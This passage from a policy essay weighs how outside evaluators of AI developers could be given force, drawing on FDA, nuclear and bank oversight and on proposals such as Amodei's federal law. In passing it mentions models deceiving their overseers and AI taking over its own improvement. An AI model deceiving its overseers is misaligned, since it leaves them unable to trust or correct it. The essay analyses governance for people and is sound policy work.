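Industry pays for much of this oversight, so who controls the money may matter more than where it comes from. A nuclear plant can't choose a friendlier inspector or stop paying after a bad report, but an AI developer can usually do something close to both.

The outsiders in the table also can't block anything by themselves. A government agency makes the final decision, and it doesn't earn money from the product. An AI developer has to weigh outside advice against its own revenue.

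None of these systems is foolproof. In 2020 an FDA advisory committee voted by a large majority that the evidence for aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, was insufficient. The FDA approved the drug the following year, and three committee members resigned. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, acid ate deep into the reactor lid for several years before workers discovered the damage in 2002, even though the plant had resident inspectors. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's review.

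The three failures have different lessons for AI. The FDA had to give reasons, but that didn't oblige it to follow the committee. The inspectors at Davis-Besse had access but missed the problem. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors found many problems but didn't make the bank fix them in time.

The Belfer Center study that found so few documented responses to AI evaluations also compares evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. It concludes that formal mechanisms for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up could make AI companies respond to findings more consistently. The bank's case suggests that remediation, verification and follow-up matter at least as much as getting a reply.

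Bank supervisors are also Amodei's model for embedded evaluators. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that those supervisors are in banks only because the government requires it, and that this kind of monitoring doesn't work without the threat of large fines. Karpf also doubts that evaluators will stay independent if they earn a fifth as much as the developer's staff working beside them, since they will eventually apply for jobs at the company. The nuclear regulator moves its resident inspectors to another site after several years because of a similar concern about familiarity.

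These comparisons have limits. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) draws on clinical trials and aviation, but notes that AI capabilities change quickly and that people disagree more about what to measure. An inspector can check a pipe against an agreed standard, but no such standard exists for how often a model may deceive its overseers.

### Intermediate remedies

Legislators have options between giving developers complete discretion and giving outsiders a veto. Several measures less burdensome than a veto would leave the final decision with the developer but make it easier to question.

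#### Consult or explain

A rule could require developers to consult outside specialists or publish their reasons for not doing so. American drug law provides a precedent. Since 2007, the FDA has had to refer a drug with a new active ingredient to an advisory committee before approving it, or summarise why it didn't.

Requiring developers to consult outsiders or explain why they didn't would suit AI well, because it allows for emergencies and for models that plainly need no outside review. But every company might publish the same sentence about a shortage of qualified experts. The FDA is a public agency with no product to sell, whereas a developer would be explaining a decision that saved it time and money. A regulator would therefore need the power to reject poor explanations, and the rule would need a clear trigger, such as a model reaching the developer's own "high" level for biological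 risk.

#### Publish who was asked

Developers could disclose which experts they approached, who declined, what they asked the experts, and how much access and time they gave them. Brundage and colleagues note that regulators and the public can rarely see the terms of developers' contracts with outside experts. Some experts on biological weapons might reasonably want to stay anonymous, and the developer could then give only their number and fields.

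This measure would cost almost nothing, and the security argument against it is weak. Companies would find it harder to choose only friendly experts, though they could still approach famous critics late and give them very little time. Listing when each expert was consulted and what access they had would help readers notice this.

#### Answer recommendations publicly

A law could require developers to publish the list suggested earlier of fixed, disputed and open findings, and to reply to each finding by a set deadline. OpenAI did some of this for gpt-oss, which suggests the idea is practical.

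Experts might become more guarded if every tentative suggestion led to a public exchange, but limiting the rule to formal written findings would mostly avoid this. Public replies would let other specialists see a company's reasons and check later whether it had done what it promised, though they wouldn't force it to make the right decision. The rule is probably the most useful of the measures for the effort it takes.

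#### Pool the funding

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit evaluators and provide funding. If developers paid into a common pool, an evaluator wouldn't have to worry about offending a particular client. The evaluator would still need access to the model, however, and the developer could refuse it.

Much would depend on who ran the pool. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body that would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed one in July, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers. That authority is private and its members fund it, but brokers generally can't opt out, and a government agency supervises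 it. Without compulsory membership and government supervision, an AI version would let the companies jointly choose their own critics.

#### Amodei's outline

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) goes further than any of these measures. It outlines a federal law that would make developers assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits so that AI doesn't completely take over the work of improving itself, and would pace progress at the frontier more generally. Anthropic had already proposed in June that governments should require developers to engage external evaluators. Under such a law, a developer could no longer decide that no outsider needed to see its model.

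Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the outline met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Amodei had acknowledged in September that Anthropic's support for regulation sometimes gets it accused of "regulatory capture", or shaping the rules for its own benefit. Responding to the September essay, Karpf similarly argued that Amodei only supports regulation that gives Anthropic an advantage, such as making its rivals adopt practices it already has.

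This objection has some merit, because a company that already hosts evaluators could meet the requirement more cheaply than its competitors. But a rule can be good even if it benefits Anthropic. Legislators could protect smaller companies by applying it only to the largest developers, as the state laws on outside assessment do. Karpf's other main objection, that evaluators are too weak without government backing, is an argument for legislation.

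A harder problem is that the institutions barely exist. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises an earlier OpenAI proposal for giving far more detail on how federal law would override state law than on the assessors on whom the rest of the proposal depends. Congress would have to settle the same questions about Amodei's evaluators, including who appoints and pays them and what happens when a developer disagrees with them.

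Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, which improves the chances of a bill, though Stanton (2026) thinks the White House may resist (*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). A narrower bill might have a better chance. It would require developers to consult outsiders or explain why they did not, and to answer serious findings in public. Such a bill would need far fewer new evaluators and would be harder to portray as a favour to Anthropic.
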